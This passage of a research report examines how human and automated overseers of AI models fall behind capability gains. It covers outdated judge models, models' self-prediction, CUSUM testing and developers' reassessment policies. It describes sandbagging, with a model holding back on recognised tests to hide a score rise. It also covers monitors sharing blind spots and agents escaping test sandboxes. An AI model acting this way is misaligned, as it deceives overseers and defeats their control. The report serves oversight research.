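where *D* is the loss on only those cases that the old version got right, and λ sets how much those cases matter. If λ is 1, a mistake on one of them counts twice as much as the same mistake elsewhere.

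This raised compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy. Raising it further sacrificed some of the accuracy gain that was the reason for updating the model. Training the new model to imitate the old one worked less well, because the new model also copied the old one's unreliable probability estimates.

Compatibility is harder to define for an agent that writes software, because there may be many acceptable answers and no fixed list of cases. A developer could check that each new version still completes a set of tasks that customers rely on, but the score would cover only those tasks.

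### When the system is stronger than people think

Most of these experiments concern people who rely on a system in cases where it fails. An overseer who guards a coding agent lightly because it seems too weak to do harm makes the opposite mistake, and a remedy for overestimating a system may not work for underestimating one.

The closest evidence comes from the drivers who underestimated their cruise control after reading about imaginary problems. Experience corrected them, because on every drive they saw the car handle the situations that were supposed to be difficult. When an agent has an ability it doesn't use, people get no such experience to correct them.

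An agent's failures could even make this kind of error worse. An engineer who sees an agent botch several routine tasks may reasonably stop relying on its code, but may also conclude that it is too clumsy to be dangerous and weaken the safeguards around it.

A compatible update does not correct outdated beliefs either, because the compatibility score leaves out new abilities. In the example with 100 cases, the score covers only the 80 that the old version got right. Improvements appear among the other 20, or on tasks outside the list. An update could score 100% and still give an agent the ability to break into a server. Users would have less reason to look at the system again because their habits would keep working.

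Descriptions and notices can correct an underestimate only if someone has found the new ability. A safety team can learn very little from the phrase "improved coding performance." The team would know what to change if it read that the new version had escaped a test sandbox in three of ten attempts, using commands on the approved list. But any error in that test would mislead everyone who read the result.

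Demonstrations have the best direct evidence for correcting outdated beliefs. At the end of Solomon and colleagues' trial, participants compared the agent's skill with their own on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant equal. Those who had seen the largest differences rated it 3.64 on average, compared with 3.09 among those who had received only notices. The first group's agents really were better, so the demonstrations seem to have moved people's beliefs in the right direction.

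The participants who had seen the largest differences were the most willing to let the agent play for them with a bonus at stake, although only the comparison with the random-board group was statistically clear. In the game, that was a sensible response to a more skilful agent. Managers who watch an impressive demonstration of a new coding agent may respond the same way and give it more permissions, even though its abilities already exceed what the safeguards can handle. Participants in these experiments didn't choose safeguards for a system that might do harm, so the results don't show whether more accurate beliefs would lead to tighter safeguards. A company that wants tighter safeguards should probably announce a new ability in a notice that also names the safeguard it defeats and the person who has to replace that safeguard.

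## Automated overseers that fall behind the systems they judge

Experience sometimes corrects people's outdated beliefs. An automated overseer usually keeps the capability belief its developers gave it until someone changes the program.

### Where an automated overseer keeps its capability belief

This belief has several parts, and each can go out of date separately. The table gives invented examples for a program that monitors a coding agent.

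| Where the belief sits | Example of an outdated assumption | What updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Bad code looks like the clumsy mistakes of an older agent | New examples with correct labels |
| Alert thresholds | A session with over 50 commands is unusual | New measurements of ordinary sessions |
| Instructions | The agent has no internet access | An edit, if someone remembers to make it |
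| Background knowledge | The best models are the ones described in last year's articles | A newer judge model, or facts added to its instructions |

A language model's background knowledge ends at its knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. That date is often uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared the cutoffs stated by developers with the models' own answers about their cutoffs and with a test of what the models knew. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's stated cutoff is January 2025, the model's own answer was April 2024, and the test found boundaries in February 2023 and December 2024. A model's choice of verb tense also reflects its cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used verb tense to infer which year each of 13 models treated as the present, and the result was within about 10 months of the cutoff on average.

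Claude Sonnet 4 was released four months after its stated knowledge cutoff. If a company had used it as a judge for a year after release, the model's knowledge would have been 16 months old by the end. The best models advance by about a generation a year on the trend in Epoch AI's index, so the judge's knowledge would not have covered the latest generation.

Developers can use a model's instructions to give it facts from after its training cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that Anthropic did this in its chat product for the January 2025 inauguration of the US president, since the model's cutoff was November 2024. A safety team could likewise describe a new agent's capabilities in an automated judge's instructions, but would have to revise the description after each update.

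Another option is to withhold the models' names. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) trained a model to divide work among other models and listed them only by number, so that familiar names would not bias its choices. A similar coordinating model in *ToolOrchestra* (2025) worked successfully with models absent from its training, but that test scored the finished work, so it doesn't show whether the coordinator judged each model's ability correctly.

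### Judges trained on weaker models' answers

The best evidence on how training examples become outdated comes from Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained judge models on answers from weaker, mostly older models, then tested the judges on answers from stronger, mostly newer ones.

Most of the results concern competition-style mathematics problems with known solutions. The weaker models solved 17% to 26% of them and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. For each problem, the judge saw two answers from the same model, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. Judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so a verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders. Random guessing would score 25%.

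The researchers started with Llama 3.1 and Ministral, which have 8 billion parameters (learned numbers) each, and Mistral Small, which has 24 billion. They trained each model in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate correct verdicts written by GPT-4o. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught it to prefer GPT-4o's correct verdicts to its incorrect ones. The third method combined the two.

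Two measures describe how well a judge lasts. Write *J*ᵥᵥₑₐₖ for a judge trained on weaker models' answers, *J*ₛₜᵣₒₙ₉ for one trained on stronger models' answers, and Acc for a judge's score on the kind of answers named in brackets. Then

FutureProof = Acc(*J*ᵥᵥₑₐₖ, strong) − Acc(*J*ᵥᵥₑₐₖ, weak)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc(*J*ₛₜᵣₒₙ₉, strong) − Acc(*J*ᵥᵥₑₐₖ, strong).

FutureProof is negative if the old judge does worse on the stronger models' answers. RefreshAdvantage is how many points a judge gains by training on those answers instead. The table shows the combined training method's scores on problems the judges had not seen. The differences are calculated from unrounded scores.

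| Judge | Old judge, weaker answers | Old judge, stronger answers | FutureProof | Retrained judge, stronger answers | RefreshAdvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | −3.2 | 59.3% | +4.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | −3.5 | 60.9% | +7.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | −6.2 | 71.1% | +5.9 |

FutureProof was negative for all nine combinations of model and training method, from −0.9 to −6.2 points. Retraining helped in all nine, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. (The largest gain was for Ministral according to the paper's scores, although its text says Mistral Small.) Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with exam questions from 14 subjects, including law and psychology. The pattern was the same but weaker. In the scores they report for two of the judges, the losses were 0.1 to 1.8 points and the gains were 1.3 to 4.4.

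FutureProof overstates how much of the loss comes from outdated training, because stronger models' answers are also harder to judge, probably since their mistakes are subtler. The three models lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on these answers even before they were trained as judges. In four of the nine combinations, the trained judge lost less than the untrained model had.

RefreshAdvantage is better evidence that judges become outdated, because it compares two judges on the same answers. Eight of the nine retrained judges also scored higher on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker models' answers, so suitable training can more than offset the extra difficulty.

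Continuing to train the old judge on some newer answers takes less compute than training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO on the mathematics problems and concluded that it removed most of the advantage of starting again for two of the three judges. But in their table of scores, continued training in the main setting recovered only about half of the possible gain on new problems for Llama, a sixth for Mistral Small and none for Ministral. The continued training was much shorter than the original training, so a longer run might recover more.

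New questions lowered scores more than new answers did. The retrained Mistral Small judge scored 81.3% on fresh answers to problems from its training set and 71.1% on problems it had never seen. An update that lets an agent take on new kinds of work could therefore make its judge less reliable, because both the tasks and the answers would be unfamiliar.

These judges were small, and companies often use much larger models that are instructed, not trained, to judge. The experiment also measured whether a judge could find the right answer, not its estimate of the other model's ability. Each pair contained one right and one wrong answer, so a judge's mistakes did not make the model that wrote the answers look better or worse.

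### Replacing the judge

Switching to a newer judge model does not reliably solve the problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested successive versions of several models on rating how well search results matched a query. With one set of instructions, the agreement of Google's Gemini Flash with the reference ratings peaked at 48.3% in version 3.6 and fell in versions 3.7 and 3.8. With another, it rose from 44.8% in version 2.5 to about 52% in the later versions. A company that upgrades its judge automatically could make its oversight worse without noticing.

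A judge can also be accurate about one model and wrong about another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), two models had almost the same true accuracy on mathematics questions, but the judge Mistral Large made one look clearly better.

| Model judged | True accuracy | Judge's estimate | Estimate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 73.8% | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 73.5% | 82.2% | 75.2% |

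The correction combines the judge's verdicts with a sample of answers whose correctness is known. Another common method, which adjusts for how often the judge wrongly accepts and rejects answers, put Gemma 3 at 66.8%, further from the truth than the uncorrected estimate. If an overseer measures a judge's error on one model and assumes the same error for the next, an update could invalidate the correction along with the original belief.

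### Whether judges underrate newer systems

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether judge models underrate systems newer than their training data. There is some reason to expect that they do, since most human forecasters have underestimated AI progress and a judge learns about AI largely from what people wrote before its cutoff, but this is only an argument by analogy.

The closest experiments change a text's label but not the text. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges consistently favoured answers labelled as new (2025) over those labelled as old (1950), which suggests they might overrate a newer system. They also ranked answers from an "unknown" source below those attributed to a person or a language model. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) likewise found that texts with no informative label often scored lowest, although the lasting effect of labels was small.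 A judge that has never encountered a model's name might treat the model as new and favour it, or treat it as unknown and mark it down.

Labels can also affect a model's ratings when they don't name a model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story requirements. The models gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had chosen them. Without labels, the models showed no preference for their own choices.

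All of these studies measure how a text is rated. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) comes closer to measuring beliefs about capability, because it asked models to predict benchmark scores from descriptions of the tests. The models predicted exact scores poorly but could often tell which benchmarks would be harder, even for results published after their cutoff. These findings mainly concern benchmark difficulty, so they don't settle whether the predictions are too low for newer systems.

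A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Experimenters could give a judge the same transcripts under the name of a model released before its training cutoff, a model released after it, an invented model, and no name at all. They could also ask the judge how likely each real model was to complete tasks with known results. If the judge underestimated mainly the models released after its cutoff, outdated knowledge would be the probable cause.

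### Asking a model what it can do

An overseer might try to avoid these problems by asking a new model what it can do, since the model could in principle report abilities that nobody has tested. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident when predicting its own success.

In the first experiment, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks and separately attempted the tasks. Most models gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than earlier ones, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

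The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. A model received nine job offers in a row and could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 for each accepted job it completed and lost $1 for each one it failed. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. On average, accepting every job would therefore earn nothing, while a model that knew exactly which jobs it could do would earn 50 cents per offer.

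The models could see how their earlier jobs had turned out, but only some became more careful. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. It earned more because it took fewer risks, not because it got better at telling which jobs it could do. GPT-4.1 barely changed and earned almost nothing. The models generally chose sensibly given their own estimates, so their losses came mostly from estimates that were too high.

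In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and revised their estimates after every step. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may estimate their abilities more accurately. The researchers turned off extended reasoning in the first two experiments because a model could otherwise have solved a task before giving its estimate. For the models tested, an overseer who trusted the estimates would usually have overestimated the system. A sandbagging model, however, could deliberately give a low estimate.

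*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that when models rated their own skill at a task from a description of it, the ratings were a comparatively unreliable guide to their results. Performance also varied widely between tasks that used the same data, so success on one task did little to predict success on another.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether a model's description of itself contains anything specific to that model. They compared predictions with results on nine tests, using nine models from six companies. They ran three of the models both with and without reasoning. Eight of the tests concern behaviour, such as lying under pressure or giving up a correct answer when a user objects. The ninth measures accuracy on exam questions in different subjects.

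The table shows the correlation between the predictions and the measured results. A value of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means the predictions are no help in estimating the results.

| Basis of the prediction | All nine tests | Exam questions only |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
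| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Models predicted their own results no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. They also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. Given only a description of the situation, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a general agent.

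The exam-question result is weaker evidence about self-knowledge, because models find largely the same subjects hard. Only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model, so each model had little distinctive to know about itself. An overseer most needs to know about abilities that earlier models lacked, and this test did not include any. Other models' results were the best guide overall, but they would not reveal such an ability.

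Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some of its predictions, but the training also changed that behaviour. The model's description of itself was therefore partly out of date almost as soon as the training ended.

### Maintaining many copies of one overseer

Automated overseers are easier to update than people. A developer can run an old judge and its replacement on the same stored cases, compare every verdict, and install the better one everywhere at once. People have to relearn one at a time, and they usually change their beliefs less than the evidence justifies.

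Stored cases can also mislead, because they come from older systems. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, the old Mistral Small judge scored 71.4% on the weaker models' answers and its retrained replacement scored 68.5%. On the stronger models' answers, the old judge scored 65.2% and the replacement scored 71.1%. A developer who tested both judges only on stored answers from the weaker models would have kept the old one.

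New cases are useful only if someone knows the right verdict. Unlike a week of a coding agent's work, the mathematics problems came with solutions. Even so, Singh and colleagues left out pairs that GPT-4o never judged correctly, because it had produced no correct verdict to train on. The retraining therefore lacked the hardest cases, and a developer whose agent is stronger than any available teacher would have to leave out many more.

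Judges can help detect when a system has outgrown its tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared transcripts of different models' work in pairs, a method for cases where benchmarks have become too easy to tell the models apart. Coding transcripts predicted hacking ability, and hacking transcripts predicted coding ability, far better than the old test scores did. When used to predict coding ability, transcripts of mathematics questions produced errors 18 times as large as those from coding transcripts, and transcripts of science questions produced errors 11 times as large. A judge that reads only a model's answers to questions could therefore miss an improvement in the model's work as an agent.

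Copies of a monitor also share its mistakes. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of a new agent's harmful actions. Three such monitors whose mistakes were independent would all miss the same harmful action only 0.1% of the time. Three identical copies that give the same verdict on the same input would still miss 10%. Most cases lie in between. If half of the missed actions are of a kind that no monitor's training examples cover, about 5% of all harmful actions will get past every monitor, however many the company adds.

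Using different models helps less than it might seem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more as the models become more capable, and that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges agreed with one another more than with the reference ratings on all seven sets of graded work. This could mean that they share errors, though mistakes in the reference ratings would have a similar effect.

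Models with similar training cutoffs do not always give similar verdicts. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), several models scored transcripts of companies' earnings calls, and those trained on data from the same period did not agree more closely. *Same Text, Different Filename* found that averaging repeated scores from several models removed some of the bias caused by labels. A company can also send cases to a person when its AI judges disagree. But this check fails if every judge has the same outdated assumption, because they will all approve the same harmful action.

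## Repeated testing and rules for reassessment

People often miss changes in an AI system, and judge models can have outdated assumptions too. An overseer can rely less on people and judge models by repeatedly testing the system on the same kind of tasks and checking whether its success rate has changed. But detecting a change helps only if someone reassesses the system and its safeguards. Companies and governments have rules for reassessment, which differ in what triggers it and who learns the result.

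### Detecting a change from a stream of results

Suppose an agent attempts 20 test tasks a day, and its safety team believes that it can solve 30% of them. One good day proves little, because an unchanged agent would solve nine or more of the 20 on about one day in nine. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence from all the tasks. After task *n*, the running total is

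*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ),

where ℓₙ is the log-likelihood ratio of the latest result. This is the natural logarithm of the result's probability if the agent has improved, divided by its probability if the agent has not. The team raises an alarm when *S* reaches a chosen level, *h*.

To look for a rise in the success rate from 30% to 45%, the team adds ln(0.45/0.30) = 0.405 for each success and subtracts 0.241 for each failure, since ln(0.55/0.70) = −0.241. While the agent is unchanged, the total falls by 0.047 per task on average, but it cannot go below zero. It therefore stays close to zero, and months of ordinary results don't build up a deficit that would delay a later alarm. After the agent improves to 45%, the total rises by about 0.050 per task. With an alarm threshold of *h* = ln 1000, or about 6.9, detection takes roughly 140 tasks, which is a week at 20 tasks a day.

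This value of *h* guarantees an average of at least 1,000 tasks between false alarms. The guarantee is cautious, and a standard approximation puts the real average at more than 20,000. A team that could accept a false alarm about every 1,000 tasks could lower *h* to about 4 and detect the improvement after roughly 80 tasks.

The same test would detect a jump to 60% in fewer than 50 tasks. A rise to only 35% would take more than 1,000 on average, because the running total still tends to fall at any success rate below about 37%. Several small updates can together push the rate above 37%, and the test will then detect the rise if the team still compares results with the original 30%. A team that resets its baseline after every update could miss the whole rise. Detecting a decline would require a second running total.

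Running such a test continuously is cheap. AISI paid an average of $10 a run for its hacking tasks, and at that price, running 20 tasks a day would cost about $73,000 a year.

### Why the alarm may not sound

Scores on easy tasks have little room to rise. If an agent's score rises from 98% to 99.5%, even a test designed to detect that exact change needs about 840 tasks, or six weeks at 20 a day. The agent may have improved much more on harder work.

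Poor elicitation can also hide a change. Suppose a new model could solve 45% of the tasks, but a token limit ends many of its runs early and it scores 33%. That is below the 37% at which the total starts to rise, so an alarm would typically come only after thousands of tasks.

A model that recognises the test could have the same effect. If it would otherwise score 45% but holds back 15 points in nine runs out of ten, its average score is 45 − 13.5 = 31.5%. A fixed set of tasks may be especially easy to recognise. The team could mix in tasks from the agent's real work, but a change in the score might then come from the new tasks. The team would therefore have to run the agent's old version on them too.

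Fixed tasks also cover only the abilities that someone thought to test. To check its beliefs more widely, a team can write down the scores it expects on many tests before each update and compare them with the results. If it predicts 30% on a test of 200 tasks, the standard error from chance is √(0.3 × 0.7/200), or 3.2 points. A score of 40% is three standard errors too high and would occur by chance about once in 1,000 tests. Even if a 40% score is harmless, it shows that the team's beliefs about the system are wrong and that its other predictions need checking.

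Incident reports can reveal abilities that nobody predicted, but a lack of incidents is weak evidence that such abilities don't exist. If reviewers find no incidents in 1,000 randomly chosen sessions, the true rate could still be as high as three per 1,000. Many companies have few other ways to find these abilities. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 companies, and most got close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

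### What current rules require

Each of the three leading US developers has a written policy on when to reassess its models. The versions compared here are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

Two sets of public rules build on such policies. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal use of their models. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

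| Rule | What triggers reassessment | How often | Does internal use count? | Required margin | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Every 3–6 months | Yes, for the riskiest models | No figure | Board, oversight trust, staff and the public |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, a large advance in an agent, or a change in use that makes earlier reports inapplicable | No fixed interval | Yes, for agents that are a large advance | No figure | Internal safety group and company leaders; the public at release |
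| Google DeepMind | A result above the alert level in an early-warning test | "Regularly" | Yes, for large-scale use that could speed up AI research | A buffer of unstated size | Governments, if a model poses a serious risk that safeguards don't address |
| EU Code | A material change in abilities, tools, computing or use, or a serious incident | Every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Only partly; the Code centres on models placed on the market | A margin suited to the risk | The EU's AI Office |
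| SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model | Summaries of internal-use risks every 3 months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule | Yes | None | The public and California's Office of Emergency Services |

Anthropic's six-month limit applies to its Risk Reports, which assess its models together. A report can describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, so its information may be seven months old by the time the next report appears. If time horizons double every four months, they more than triple in that time. The policy therefore also requires a separate analysis of an individual model in the two cases listed in the table.

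For internal models, Anthropic has 30 days to publish that analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. A company that underestimates a new model may never make that determination, so the 30 days may never start. Any rule that depends on a developer noticing a "significant" or "material" change has the same problem. A simpler trigger, such as any change of model, avoids it but leads to many unnecessary reassessments.

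What a developer does after a reassessment also matters. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reduce its own risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The 2026 rewrite replaced this commitment with public goals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company says these goals are not hard commitments. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

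### Intervals and margins

Reassessing a system on a fixed schedule can catch changes that nobody reported, such as an update to connected software, but safeguards can still be inadequate between reviews. Carlucci and colleagues set a stricter requirement that safeguards match or exceed a system's actual capabilities at all times. To come close to meeting it, a company would have to reassess the system before each known change and use scheduled reviews to catch the rest.

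Reviewing more often can also make reviews worse. Anthropic originally required a full assessment after every three months of improvements to a finished model. In October 2024 it extended this to six months because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. It kept a separate requirement to reassess after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it.

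A company can avoid part of this trade-off by running a small test continuously and starting a full assessment when that test triggers an alarm. The full assessment needs experts, new tasks and careful elicitation, while the small test mostly needs computing time. The company would still need infrequent scheduled reviews, since the small test can fail without anyone noticing.

A safety margin is harder to set than a testing interval. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models it tested and the level it considered dangerous. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because it could not confidently predict how large the buffer needed to be.

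A buffer fixed in compute also lasts for less time when progress speeds up. In an example from the Anthropic policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, but grows 81-fold if AI progress doubles in speed. A sixfold buffer would last about ten months at the normal rate and five at the faster one. At the faster rate, a company that still held reviews every six months could use up the buffer before the next review.

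The EU Code comes closest to naming the errors that a margin has to cover. It tells developers to allow for abilities that their tests failed to draw out, improvements after the test, and safeguards that people get around, but it leaves the size of the margin to each developer. A developer could estimate this from its own record, for example by comparing its earlier test results with what the same models later proved able to do.

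When uncertain, Anthropic has also acted before a model clearly crossed a threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model could not yet automate AI research to the degree its policy treated as dangerous. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it wanted. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and had already committed to do the same for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

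### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

Another way to handle updates is the predetermined change control plan, which the maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that the plan originally had two parts, one listing the changes the maker expects to make and the other setting out how it will make them and keep the device safe and effective. The maker also has to monitor how the device performs in use. The FDA's later guidance adds an assessment of the benefits and risks of the planned changes.

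Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each. For example, a company might plan to retrain its tumour-detection program using scans from additional hospitals. The plan would state what data the company will use, which patients it will test the program on, and how accurate the new version must be. If the new version misses the target, the company cannot release it under the plan. A new use, such as diagnosing a different disease, would generally need a separate review.

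This leaves less discretion than the AI companies' rules do, because the maker and the regulator agree on the acceptable changes before there is a new version to sell. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a change to a high-risk system does not count as a substantial modification if the provider foresaw it and included it in the original assessment.

The approach suits a tumour detector because the detector has a defined purpose and doctors can check its results. But a developer who trains a stronger general-purpose model cannot list its new abilities in advance. A plan could still cover changes that the developer chooses directly, such as new tools, larger token budgets and wider permissions.

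It could also limit what a new model may do until it has passed certain tests. A plan for a coding agent might give a new model the old one's permissions only if it fails to escape a replica of the sandbox in 100 attempts with a large token budget. Otherwise, the agent would run without network access until the safety team had strengthened the sandbox. Zero escapes would still leave some doubt, because a model that escapes in 3% of attempts has about a 5% chance of failing all 100.

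### Amodei's proposal for a waiting period

In his November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules that would give overseers more time to test each new model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for US legislation that would require:

- a risk assessment whenever a company begins to train a new frontier model or use it internally
- testing by government agencies or by organisations they license
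- outside evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee
- a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable model can help improve future frontier models.

An agency could extend the wait substantially, and the government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that states could exceed, so rules such as SB 53 could remain in force.

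The wait addresses the "model swap discontinuity" because the company would have time to test a model and update its monitors before the model helped to build the next one. But as described, it would not stop the company from using the new model for other internal work, where outdated safeguards could also fail. Someone would also have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and a model that did badly on a weak test might be exempted from the wait.

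Some errors would also take longer than 90 days to find. A running test on short tasks can detect a large improvement within a week. But reviewers would wait about 119 days on average to see the ability in the earlier example, which appears in one session out of 500.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the waiting period but considers it too short. Lifland uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much various delays would postpone two milestones.

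| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The first row also assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, assumptions Lifland calls generous. Lifland would prefer to limit the computing power companies can spend on AI research. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress and probably an international agreement. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

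Anthropic has begun to try parts of the plan. It will adopt the 14-day wait as an experiment, and it has announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to the model's release that gives researchers time to develop new protections. Lifland says the delay postpones the main training run while other research continues, and would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January.

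Others object to who is making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI riskier but questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. They also report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic. That makes it less likely that the idea serves Anthropic alone, but all three companies could benefit from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

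Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that states should be free to go further, but objects that even Anthropic's own safety standards are badly inadequate. On that view, a law that brought every company up to Anthropic's level would still leave the main risks in place.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could correct a company's beliefs about its own models, because they see evidence that outsiders don't and have less reason than the company to interpret it favourably. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

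A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such a team could not hold the company to account. Gyges considers METR too small and too close to the industry, citing METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges's most serious objection is that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Legislation of the kind Amodei proposes would deal with that objection but not with the shortage of independent experts.

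METR's first assessment after the announcement shows what an evaluator can achieve with access but no legal authority. Anthropic removed much of the key evidence from the assessment, but METR had the right to disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, though they cannot check it. Even with access, METR could not settle every question, because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how it fit together.

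### Whether companies follow their rules

The most specific evidence comes from Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under its policy. The company had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some of them left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several attempts. In one field, Anthropic did not design the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it had no method that could do so with confidence.

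Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is probably true of the three-day delay. The missing elicitation is more worrying because it can make a dangerous model look safe. The company responded to the late tests by extending the interval between tests, and to the missing buffer by dropping the buffer requirement. It gave reasons for both changes, which may have improved the tests but also made the policy easier to comply with.

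Anthropic disclosed these lapses voluntarily, and few companies make similar checks possible. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies zero for involving internal auditors. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall without new research. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell such a change from a sensible revision when a company doesn't publish its reasons.

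It is also often unclear who has to carry out a rule. The public documents that Carlucci and colleagues examined name nobody as responsible for reporting incidents or preparing the quarterly risk summaries, although California law requires large developers to do both. Anthropic's current policy is clearer about its own reports. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must approve each report and share it promptly with the board and the oversight trust. At least 200 employees receive an unredacted copy.

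Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and another in August, within the required interval. The August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. A company can therefore follow its schedule and still be wrong about its models. The policy also provides for an outside review about once a year, but that review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.
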